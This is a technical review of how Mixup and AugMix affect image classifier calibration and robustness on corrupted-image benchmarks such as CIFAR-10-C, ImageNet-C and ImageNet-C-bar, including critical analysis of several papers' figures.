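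### Calibration on clean and corrupted images

A classifier that is right 79% of the time shouldn't be 99% sure, so lower confidence isn't a fault in itself. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives its top class, matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence. An inaccurate classifier can still be calibrated, since a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave every class a probability of 10% would be right 10% of the time.

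To measure calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the test images by confidence and divide them into bins of 100. In each bin they take the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared difference. Accuracy in such small bins varies by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy could have an RMS error of up to about 2%.

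These are the means over the four networks of the AugMix paper, in per cent:

| Training | RMS calibration error, clean CIFAR-10 | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 |

Compared with standard training, Mixup more than doubles the calibration error on clean images but halves it on corrupted ones. The direction of each change is the same for all four networks.

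The reversal makes sense once the direction of the error is included. Standard networks tend to be overconfident, while Mixup can make a network underconfident. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which makes overconfidence worse but first reduces underconfidence. Invented numbers show the effect:

| Test images | Standard: accuracy | Standard: confidence | Mixup: accuracy | Mixup: confidence |
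|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| Mildly corrupted | 86% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| Severely corrupted | 55% | 85% | 62% | 69% |

On clean photographs, the standard network is overconfident by 3 points and the Mixup network is underconfident by 13. On the two sets of corrupted images, the standard network is overconfident by 8 and 30 points, while the Mixup network is underconfident by 10 points on the first and overconfident by 7 on the second. Ignoring the signs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images is 19 points for the standard network and 8.5 for the Mixup network.

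AugMix improves calibration differently. It uses ordinary labels, which don't train the network to be unsure. Its accuracy falls much less on corrupted images, which leaves less room for overconfidence, and the consistency loss may also discourage it.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that AugMix was better calibrated than Mixup on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the RMS calibration errors were 22.7% for standard training, 12.1% for Mixup and 9.4% for AugMix. These are close to the CIFAR-10-C figures above, so they probably also come from corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 31.2%, 13.0% and 18.8%. Mixup was better calibrated there even though it misclassified 48.0% of corrupted images, compared with 35.4% for AugMix. One possible reason is that low confidence is more appropriate when a network gets nearly half of the images wrong. The researchers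 trained AugMix without its consistency loss, so the full method might have done better.

### The effect of α on calibration

More recent papers mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute differences in the bins instead of squaring them. ECE and RMS values are not directly comparable, especially when the bins also differ.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of α. All figures are percentages:

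| Training | ECE, clean | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.34 | 17.56 | 75.45 |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 2.52 | 10.14 | 76.97 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 11.38 | 10.89 | 78.45 |
| Mixup, α = 0.6 | 11.32 | 10.44 | 78.66 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 14.70 | 12.57 | 79.16 |

At α = 0.2, Mixup-trained classifiers were better calibrated than those with standard training on both clean and corrupted images. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where clean ECE was 3.53% with Mixup and 10.07% with standard training. Poor calibration on clean images therefore comes from strong mixing, not from Mixup in general. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sudden jump between α = 0.2 and 0.4 may not be typical.

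These figures also show that most of the calibration error at α = 1 is underconfidence. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the bin's error rate, because confidence can't go above 100%. Overconfidence can therefore contribute no more to the ECE than the classifier's overall error rate. The network's clean accuracy was 95.69%, so overconfidence accounts for at most 4.3 of the 14.7 points and underconfidence for at least 10.4.

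A network trained with NoisyMix, which combines ideas from both methods, can be underconfident but also robust. At α = 1, its ECE was 20.39% on clean images and 21.17% on CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy on the corrupted images was still 91.45%, so by the same reasoning at least 12.6 of the 21.17 points come from underconfidence. Corruption improves an underconfident network's calibration only if its accuracy falls towards its confidence.

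Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by penalizing networks whose loss changes sharply when the pixels change slightly. In their main experiment with α = 1, this lowered Mixup's ECE from 14.03% to 7.54% on clean images and from 12.44% to 7.25% on corrupted ones, and slightly raised accuracy on both. At α = 0.2, a weaker penalty still helped on clean images but raised the ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 10.14% to 10.98%. If the penalty makes networks more confident, that would explain why it helps less when there is little underconfidence to correct.

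### Correcting the confidence

Other recent work also finds that Mixup's calibration depends on how strongly it blends. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports high sensitivity to α. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that strong blending leads to underconfidence, while most calibration methods are designed to correct overconfidence. They add a second classifier whose weights are fixed in a symmetrical arrangement, so that a single scaling factor controls its confidence. They make this classifier more confident when the network trains with Mixup and less confident when it trains normally. During training, their method compares confidence with accuracy and adjusts the balance between the two classifiers.

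A simpler correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's raw scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing the top class. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), Mixup lowered the ECE on ordinary test images from 12.94% to 8.68%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 2.63% without Mixup and 2.14% with it, so most of Mixup's advantage disappeared. The temperatures were 1.6 without Mixup and 1.3 with it, so both networks had been overconfident, but the Mixup network less so.

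Mixup's calibration advantage on corrupted images may come only from lower confidence. A standard network with a high temperature would also be less confident, and might be just as well calibrated on CIFAR-10-C. A temperature that corrected a Mixup network's underconfidence on clean images would also make it more confident on corrupted ones, which could remove some of its advantage. The AugMix paper compares the networks without temperature scaling, so its results can't show whether Mixup improves calibration beyond the effect of lowering confidence.

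A variant of Mixup with ordinary labels avoids causing underconfidence. *InstructMixup* (2026) edits parts of a photograph but keeps its label, and reports an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest of the mixing methods it compares. It attributes this to the absence of soft labels, but that isn't the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues showed that giving each blend one randomly chosen label can produce the same average loss as soft labels do. It probably matters more that InstructMixup never labels an image with a second class, so the network isn't trained to reserve probability for one.

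Medina and colleagues provide a further test by adding Mixup to distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". Only the student trained on blends. These are the students' results on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Teacher | Accuracy and confidence without Mixup | ECE without Mixup | ECE with Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.8 and 86.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
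| ViT-B/16 | 82.8 and 87.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.0 and 88.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.6 and 76.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

Mixup improved calibration for the three students that were overconfident without it, but slightly worsened calibration for the one that was underconfident. The second result contradicts Medina and colleagues' statement that adding Mixup to distillation always lowers the ECE.

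Their claim that the combination reduces overconfidence tenfold, compared with a student trained without a teacher, is also doubtful. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, yet they report 86.0% confidence, 70.1% accuracy and an ECE of 12.7% for the ImageNet student without a teacher. That ECE should be at least 15.9%. The figures in the table above pass this check.

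## AugMix-trained classifiers on their own training distortions

Only one published study appears to report how accurately AugMix-trained classifiers label AugMix images. In *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, a short workshop paper, Vihari Piratla and Shiv Shankar tested AugMix-trained classifiers on CIFAR test photographs altered with the operations that AugMix uses in training. They conclude that these classifiers overfit their augmented training images, and that AugMix could make classifiers more robust than it does.

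### Accuracy with and without blending

One of the two settings Piratla and Shankar varied was the severity of the distortions, on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained at severity 3 and tested at 3 and 5. The published AugMix code draws each operation's strength at random below a limit set by the severity, so rotations reach about 9 degrees at severity 3 and 15 at severity 5. About three in five of the strengths drawn at severity 5 are therefore within the training range.

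The other setting was blending. They either blended the distorted image with the original photograph, as in training, or used the distorted image directly. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.6 | 71.2 |
| Severity 3, blended | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Severity 3, unblended | 88.9 | 65.4 |
| Severity 5, blended | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| Severity 5, unblended | 87.0 | 61.4 |

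The second row is the CIFAR version of A(AugMix, AugMix). Accuracy on these images is lower than on clean photographs, by 0.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 for CIFAR-100. This is unsurprising because full AugMix training uses labels only with the clean photographs. Leaving out the blending at severity 3 lowers accuracy by another 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100, a larger reduction than from keeping the blending and raising the severity to 5 (1.7 and 3.1 points).

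The paper doesn't say which network produced these figures. The clean CIFAR-10 accuracy is lower than that of all four AugMix-trained networks Hendrycks and colleagues tested. The closest of the four is their All Convolutional Network, at 93.5%.

The unblended images matter because they are one endpoint of the blends used in training, where the original photograph's weight m is 0. Piratla and Shankar expected a network trained on blends across the full range of m to do well at both ends, and they were surprised that accuracy fell at the distorted end.

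How familiar this endpoint is depends on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. If the unblended images still average three distorted copies, the network has seen many similar ones, because m is below 0.1 for one training image in ten. If each unblended image is a single distorted copy, similar training images are much rarer. The chance that one particular copy makes up more than 90% of an AugMix image is

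∫ from 0.9 to 1 of (1 − 0.9/u)² du ≈ 0.00035

With three copies, that is about one image in 950. The network would then have rarely trained on such images, so a fall in accuracy would be less surprising.

If the unblended images do average three copies, the table also indicates that accuracy stays close to the clean level for most blends and drops mainly when little of the original is left. If accuracy fell at a constant rate as m went from 1 to 0, the score on blended images would be halfway between the clean and unblended scores, or 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on CIFAR-100 at severity 3. The actual scores are higher, at 91.8% and 69.9%.

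### Fragile classifiers or damaged pictures

Piratla and Shankar describe AugMix's robustness as fragile. But their table shows only how much each model's performance drops from one set of images to another, so part of each drop may come from the second set being harder to classify.

The CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, is 5.8 points less accurate on unblended images at severity 3 than on clean photographs. Nobody appears to have published the accuracy of a classifier trained on unblended images, so it is unclear how much retraining would reduce this loss.

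Distortion could easily remove useful content from CIFAR photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. A shift of five pixels pushes almost a sixth of the picture out of the frame, and a chain can contain more than one shift. Posterising also merges similar shades. People might do worse on these pictures too, but Piratla and Shankar did not test people.

"Overfitting" is also an odd description of these accuracies. A network that had overfitted its training distortions would do well on them and badly on others, but the table shows somewhat lower accuracy on distortions the network was trained on. This could equally mean that it hasn't learned them well enough. Piratla and Shankar use the word differently, to mean that a network relies on separate features for clean and augmented images, and they support that claim mainly with their two internal measurements.

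The table also has no clean-trained classifier, so it can't show how much AugMix training helps on these images. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 with flips and shifts as the only augmentation, then plotted its internal features for AugMix versions of training photographs from three classes. The AugMix images spread out more than the clean ones, but the three classes stayed well apart and very few images came near the boundaries between them. A clean-trained network may therefore already classify most blended AugMix images correctly. The evidence is weak because the network had trained on the source photographs and the plot shows only three classes and no accuracies.

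Classifiers trained with augmentations other than AugMix also lose some accuracy on single images altered as in training. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) tests CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers on their own training augmentations. In most experiments, the researchers had to average the predictions for at least four altered versions of a photograph to match the accuracy on one ordinary central crop.

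All these scores are averages over random distortions, so they could miss a greater weakness to the worst distortions. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) finds that training with random rotations and shifts makes networks more robust to random rotations and shifts, but not significantly more robust to the worst ones within the same range. Likewise, an AugMix-trained classifier that gets 65.4% of unblended images right on average could misclassify many more than 34.6% of photographs under at least one distortion from its training range. Testing ten distortions of each photograph and counting the photograph as correct only if all ten predictions are right would give an estimate of how often this happens.

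### Detecting distortion inside the network

The first internal measurement asks how easily one can tell clean and augmented images apart from the numbers a network calculates for them. At each layer, the network represents an image as a list of numbers. Piratla and Shankar took these lists for 40,000 images, half of them clean and half augmented, and trained a linear discriminator. This is a simple classifier that adds up the numbers with fixed weights and answers "clean" or "augmented" depending on the total. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new images, its accuracies in per cent were:

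| Dataset and network | Penultimate layer | Layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All Convolutional Network | 50.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.9 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100, All Convolutional Network | 52.3 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 51.0 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.5 | 76.8 |

The idea comes from a theoretical bound on how much worse a classifier can do on one kind of data than on another. The bound includes a measure of how different the two kinds look to the network:

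d = 2(1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the best discriminator's error rates on clean and augmented images. It runs from 0, for guessing, to 2, for perfect separation. With equal numbers of each kind, the ImageNet accuracies correspond to d ≈ 0.18 at the penultimate layer and d ≈ 1.07 at the layer before it.

Piratla and Shankar take the second column as evidence that the network processes clean and augmented images largely separately until just before the end. The first column supports a more favourable reading. Distortion is visible in the pixels, so a network that ends up ignoring it must discard that information at some layer. The final layer calculates the class scores from the penultimate layer's outputs. Because the final layer is linear, a linear discriminator is a suitable test of what it can use, and the discriminator detects almost no trace of distortion in the penultimate layer.

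A distortion can be detectable without affecting the prediction. For example, rotation can leave black corners, and one number in the list might record how dark the picture's edges are. A discriminator could use that number to spot rotated images even if the later layers don't use it to tell a dog from a wolf.

Accuracy could also fall by several points on images that the discriminator can hardly tell from clean ones, so the low figures in the first column don't prove robustness. For example, if distortion made some dogs look like wolves to the network and as many wolves look like dogs, the classifier would make more mistakes, but the clean and distorted collections could look the same overall. The discriminator would then have to guess.

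The discriminator test also lacks a clean-trained network for comparison. If the discriminator scored 95% on the layers of such a network, its 76.8% on the AugMix-trained ResNet-50 would look like a success for AugMix.

### Splitting the final classifier into two parts

For the second measurement, Piratla and Shankar took the penultimate representations of 20,000 clean and 20,000 augmented training images. They fitted the best linear classifier for each set separately, then split the two lists of weights into a shared part and a specific part:

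w_clean = w_c + γ_clean w_s

w_aug = w_c + γ_aug w_s

Here w_c is the shared part and w_s is a direction at right angles to it, which the two classifiers use in different amounts, γ_clean and γ_aug. The reported figure is the size of the specific parts divided by the size of the shared part:

ratio = √(‖γ_clean w_s‖² + ‖γ_aug w_s‖²) / √(2‖w_c‖²)

A ratio of zero means the same classifier is best for both kinds of image. The ratio was 0.5 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the All Convolutional Network, it was 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. For the Wide ResNet, it was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

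For example, a ratio of 0.5 can arise with two features whose weights are (1, 0.5) for clean images and (1, −0.5) for augmented ones. The shared part is (1, 0), the specific parts are 0.5 and −0.5 on the second feature, and the ratio is √0.5/√2 = 0.5. The second feature counts as evidence for a class in one kind of image and against it in the other, a conflict that could harm robustness.

Weights of (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.7) also give exactly 0.5, since 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.5. Here both classifiers use the second feature in the same direction, but one relies on it more. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether a feature misleads on one kind of image or is useful on both.

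Chance also inflates the ratio. Two classifiers fitted to different samples of clean images would have somewhat different weights, and the split would assign that difference to a specific part. This could matter a lot on ImageNet, because 20,000 images provide only about 20 per class, while ResNet-50's penultimate layer has 2,048 numbers. Fitting two classifiers to separate sets of clean images would show how large the ratio is without any distortion, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

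An earlier draft of *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation* reports the same accuracies and discriminator results as the published version, but its ratios for the Wide ResNet, 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, are seven or eight times as large. Both versions use the same formula for the ratio, and neither explains the difference.

The published paper also reports that, on a given dataset, networks with higher ratios had lower corruption error, but the published figures show the opposite. In the CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C results of Hendrycks and colleagues, the All Convolutional Network, which has the higher ratio, also has the higher error. This would fit the argument that specific parts harm robustness, but the comparison covers only two networks, which differ in many other ways.

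A more direct test counts against that argument. In a footnote, Piratla and Shankar report that removing the specific part from the final classifiers of trained networks made the mean corruption error worse, though they give no figure. The specific part therefore seems to help with corrupted images, at least in a network that has already been trained. A network trained without it from the start might learn better features, and they suggest trying this, but the footnote contains no evidence for it.

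Later methods support the more modest claim that AugMix leaves room for improvement. AugMix chooses its blending weights at random, whereas Wang and colleagues choose them to make each image as hard as possible for the network. Their full method outperformed earlier ones by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. It also changes how the network normalises its internal values, and the harder images alone brought only a small gain over AugMix. These results don't show that overfitting had held AugMix back.

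### ImageNet and the crossed cells

The accuracy table covers only CIFAR. Piratla and Shankar used an ImageNet classifier for the two internal measurements but did not report its accuracy on AugMix images. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent table for ImageNet or a replication of their experiments.

The nearest ImageNet evidence concerns how stable predictions are on the ImageNet-P sequences that shift or rotate a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues compared an AugMix-trained ResNet-50 with a standard one on the same images and found that AugMix lowered the flip rate from 43% to 25% for shifts and from 53% to 32% for rotations. Both reductions are about 40%, compared with an average of 35% over all ten kinds of sequence. Flip rates don't measure accuracy, though, because a prediction can be stable and wrong.

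No results seem to have been published for A(AugMix, Mixup) or A(Mixup, AugMix), even on CIFAR. Papers that include both methods test the classifiers on other images. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) uses clean ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-C, and *IPMix* (2023) adds tests such as adversarial attacks and anomaly detection. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) combines the methods in training by applying a more selective form of Mixup to pairs of AugMix images. On CIFAR-100 this lowered the clean error by 3.95 points and the corruption error by 2.31 points compared with AugMix, but it doesn't show how accurately a network trained with only one method classifies the other's images.

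There are reasons to expect AugMix-trained networks to lose accuracy on Mixup images, and Mixup-trained networks to lose accuracy on AugMix images. AugMix training includes double outlines but never a second object, so it doesn't train a network to judge which of two objects is more prominent. Mixup training includes overlaid pictures but no slanted or posterised ones. The result for Mixup images would also depend heavily on α. Testing publicly available ResNet-50 networks would be enough to fill both cells on ImageNet, as with the empty cells for clean training.

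## Corruptions that do not resemble the training distortions

Hendrycks and colleagues left contrast, brightness and similar operations out of AugMix so that ImageNet-C would test it on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether this precaution is enough. They suspected that an augmentation helps when its images look like the corrupted ones, even if the two transformations have different names.

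The first experiment was a small one on CIFAR-10. Several networks were each trained with a single basic operation, using overlaid altered copies of each photograph much as AugMix does. All the networks were then tested on motion blur, which none had trained on. Those trained with geometric operations did much better than a network trained on clean images, while colour operations brought no improvement. A likely reason is that overlaid copies of a slightly shifted photograph look like motion blur. This may also explain why AugMix stabilised predictions on the motion-blur sequences of ImageNet-P more than on the shifted or rotated ones.

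### A distance between distortions

To go beyond one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how alike two distortions are. Comparing pixels would not work, since two samples of the same noise differ at almost every pixel but look the same to a person. They used a classifier trained with only ordinary cropping and flipping, and measured how a distortion changes the numbers in its last hidden layer. The average change over many photographs gives each distortion t a position in a feature space:

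f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here x is a photograph and h(x) is the list of numbers the network calculates for it. Two distortions are perceptually similar if their positions are close together.

An augmentation method has many positions, because each random draw gives a different distortion. The distance between its average position and that of a corruption predicts errors poorly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero.

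They therefore proposed the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD), which uses only the closest augmentation in a large random sample A:

MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

The average runs over random versions c of one corruption, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose, for example, that impulse noise always lies at (10, 0) and motion blur at (0, 10). If half of the training images have impulse noise and the rest have motion blur, their average position is (5, 5), which is 7.1 from impulse noise. If only 5% have impulse noise, the average is (0.5, 9.5) and its distance from impulse noise is 13.4. The MSD is zero in both cases because both samples contain impulse noise.

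The training distortion most similar to a corruption can matter more than the average distortion because networks learn from rare examples. Training in the CIFAR-10 experiments uses about 5 million distorted images, so a distortion that appears once in 1,000 draws still appears about 5,000 times. A broad augmentation method can therefore prepare a network for many different corruptions, even though the average of its distortions is not close to any of them.

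One weakness of MSD is that a larger sample can lower it but never raise it, so values are comparable only if they come from samples of the same size. A very large sample might also include a distortion too rare to affect training. Mintun and colleagues used 100,000 draws for every method.

### Does distance predict error?

The nine AugMix operations form 512 subsets, counting the empty one. Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each subset, measured its error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption, and compared the errors with the MSDs. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Using a different network to calculate the feature space gave similar results.

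Some of the correlation could come from the variety of the training distortions instead of their resemblance to the corruptions. A larger set of operations produces more kinds of distortion, so one of them is more likely to be close to any given corruption, which lowers the MSD. Training on more varied images might also make a network more robust for reasons other than resemblance.

Individual operations also help selectively, which supports resemblance as the better explanation. Including solarising greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly affected the distance to motion blur, while including horizontal shifts greatly reduced only the distance to motion blur. The errors changed in line with these distances.

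In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues kept the number of distortions fixed. They drew 100,000 AugMix distortions, sorted them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets without the consistency loss. About 1,000 randomly chosen distortions were enough to match normal AugMix training. About 100 of the closest ones did better, although the improvement levelled off at around 1 percentage point. Networks trained on the most distant distortions did around 5 points worse.

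Using the test corruptions to choose the training images isn't a fair way to train a classifier for CIFAR-10-C, but it does show that the choice of training distortions can matter more than their number. The subsets closest to the test corruptions and those most distant from them may also differ in strength or variety, so resemblance may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Building ImageNet-C-bar

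If AugMix succeeds in large part because its training distortions resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, it should do less well on corruptions unlike those. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C).

They started with 30 new corruptions at ten severities each, all mild enough for a person to recognise the picture. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruptions at five severities. A candidate qualified only if an ordinarily trained network had an average error on it within 1% of the network's error on ImageNet-C. Without this rule, the selection would probably have favoured the most severe corruptions, since stronger distortions tend to lie further away in feature space.

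For every corruption in a candidate set, Mintun and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, this time between average positions. They repeated the procedure five times and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. These are blue noise, brown noise, Perlin noise and plasma noise (the last two look like clouds), a checkerboard, concentric waves, a single-frequency wave pattern, two kinds of sparkle, and the rippled refraction seen through moving water. The procedure used only an ordinarily trained network, and they fixed it before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

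The matching worked well, as standard ResNet-50 networks had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. But similar errors for one kind of classifier don't guarantee that both sets leave equal room for improvement. If the new corruptions destroyed more of the picture and the old ones were merely unfamiliar, every augmentation would reduce error less on the new set.

To check whether ImageNet-C-bar is harder than ImageNet-C in general, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as their design or a larger training set. Three had errors 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar, one had nearly the same error on both, and one had an error 1.1 points higher. So the new set doesn't seem to be harder in general.

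### AugMix on both sets

These are the average top-1 errors of the ResNet-50 networks, in per cent, with no division by AlexNet's errors. The last two columns give the improvement over standard training in percentage points:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement, C | Improvement, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
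| Stylised photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make difficult, and DeepAugment distorts an image's representation inside a network. The ANT and DeepAugment figures come from released networks trained with different settings, while the rest are averages over five runs.

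Every method improves less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. AugMix and Patch Gaussian have almost the same error on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix keeps 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian only about 13%.

On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C to 16.0% on the corresponding new set, an increase of 4.9 points. (The paper's main table gives 5.9, which looks like a slip, since the appendix has 4.9.) The standard network's error went from 27.0% to 27.1%.

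The claim that AugMix handles unforeseen corruptions therefore needs qualifying. Excluding blur from the augmentations does little to make it unforeseen if overlaid, shifted copies of an image look like blur. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should be as careful about augmentations that look similar to the test corruptions as about identical ones. They compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. With only about ten basic operations and 15 corruptions, a method can easily fit the benchmark by accident. They recommend a held-out set of dissimilar corruptions. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

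There is still a reasonable case for AugMix. It gave an improvement of 5.3 points on corruptions that were chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C and that nobody had tuned it for. This is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.2 points for both standard training and AugMix. The experiment also removes an earlier doubt about training length. Mintun and colleagues trained the standard and AugMix networks with the same basic recipe, and AugMix still lowered the ImageNet-C error by 8.9 points, close to the 10.2-point difference between the released networks.

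The improvement is very uneven, however. Here are AugMix's results on the individual corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, in per cent:

| Corruption | Standard error | AugMix error |
|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6 | 43.2 |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Concentric waves | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| Refraction | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 46.1 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 |
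| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.8 |

AugMix changed the errors on the two sparkle corruptions by no more than 0.3 points. Blue noise alone accounts for almost half of the total improvement, and without it AugMix's average improvement falls from 5.3 points to 3.0. Blue noise is also the least convincing member of the new set, because Mintun and colleagues concede that it resembles impulse noise and that their measure may not have detected the similarity.

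It is also unclear whether these AugMix networks used the consistency loss. The later PixMix paper describes them as trained without it, but the networks' CIFAR-10-C error of 11.1% is close to the 11.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported with the loss, and well below the 13.1% without it. The figures aren't enough to tell whether the loss helps more on unfamiliar corruptions than the AugMix images do.

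### Mixup and AugMix compared directly

Mintun and colleagues left Mixup out because its averaged labels make it harder to isolate the effect of the images. Three later papers tested AugMix and Mixup on both sets of corruptions.

In *PixMix* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it for 90 epochs with each method, using AugMix without the consistency loss. *IPMix* (2023) also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, for 180 epochs and with α = 0.2 for Mixup. The most recent comparison comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, whose Mixup and AugMix networks have clean accuracies of 76.7% and 76.2%, in the usual range for a ResNet-50. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

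| Source | Test set and measure | Standard | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | ImageNet-C, mCE | 78.2 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| PixMix | ImageNet-C-bar, error | 61.0 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| IPMix | ImageNet-C, mCE | 78.6 | 76.5 | 68.5 |
| IPMix | ImageNet-C-bar, error | 60.2 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | ImageNet-C, mCE | 76.7 | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | ImageNet-C-bar, mCE | 79.4 | 71.4 | 74.8 |

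The IPMix table doesn't label its measure for ImageNet-C-bar, but the figures must be error rates, because its CIFAR-10 column falls from 26.4 for standard training to 13 for the method marked as best. The ImageNet-C-bar figures are probably not divided by AlexNet's error rates, because the 60.2 for standard training is close to the 61.0 in the PixMix table.

AugMix is ahead of Mixup on ImageNet-C in two of the three comparisons. On ImageNet-C-bar, Mixup is slightly ahead or level in all three. None of these results has error bars. If single runs vary about as much as those of Mintun and colleagues, the 0.2-point difference in the IPMix table is too small to separate the two methods, while the 1.5-point difference in the PixMix table is probably not due to chance. AugMix's advantage over Mixup on ImageNet-C, already small in the NoisyMix tests, does not seem to extend to corruptions unlike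 the training distortions.

AugMix's 8-point lead over Mixup in the IPMix table may be too large, because the table's mCE values for Mixup (76.5%) and Cutout (73.1%) may be swapped. The PixMix table has the opposite order, with 72.7% for Mixup and 76.9% for Cutout, and IPMix's own ImageNet-C-bar results also put Mixup well ahead of Cutout. If the values are swapped, AugMix's lead is 4.6 points.

Yang and colleagues' AugMix network is weaker than the original, with lower clean accuracy (76.2% against 77.5%) and a higher mCE (72.8% against either 68.4% or 65.3%). Shorter training or a missing consistency loss could explain this, and a stronger AugMix network might have changed the ranking of the methods on ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that take the three-dimensional scene into account. The mCE on this set was 73.2% for standard training,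 70.1% for Mixup and 70.3% for AugMix.

The near-tie between Mixup and AugMix is specific to ImageNet. On the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, IPMix reports errors of 22.4% for Mixup and 19.3% for AugMix. On CIFAR-100, the errors are 50% for Mixup and 41% for AugMix.

Resemblance could also explain Mixup's relatively good results on ImageNet-C-bar. Many of the new corruptions lay a pattern over the photograph, such as waves, a checkerboard or clouds of noise. Mixup similarly overlays a faint second photograph, which the network has to distinguish from the main object. Measuring the MSD between Mixup and the new corruptions would directly test this explanation.

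The results for PixMix fit the same idea. PixMix keeps a photograph's original label but repeatedly blends the photograph with distorted copies of itself or with pictures from a separate collection of fractals and feature visualisations (synthetic pictures that strongly activate one part of a network). It lowered the error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%, a drop of 16.7 points, compared with 4.5 for AugMix.

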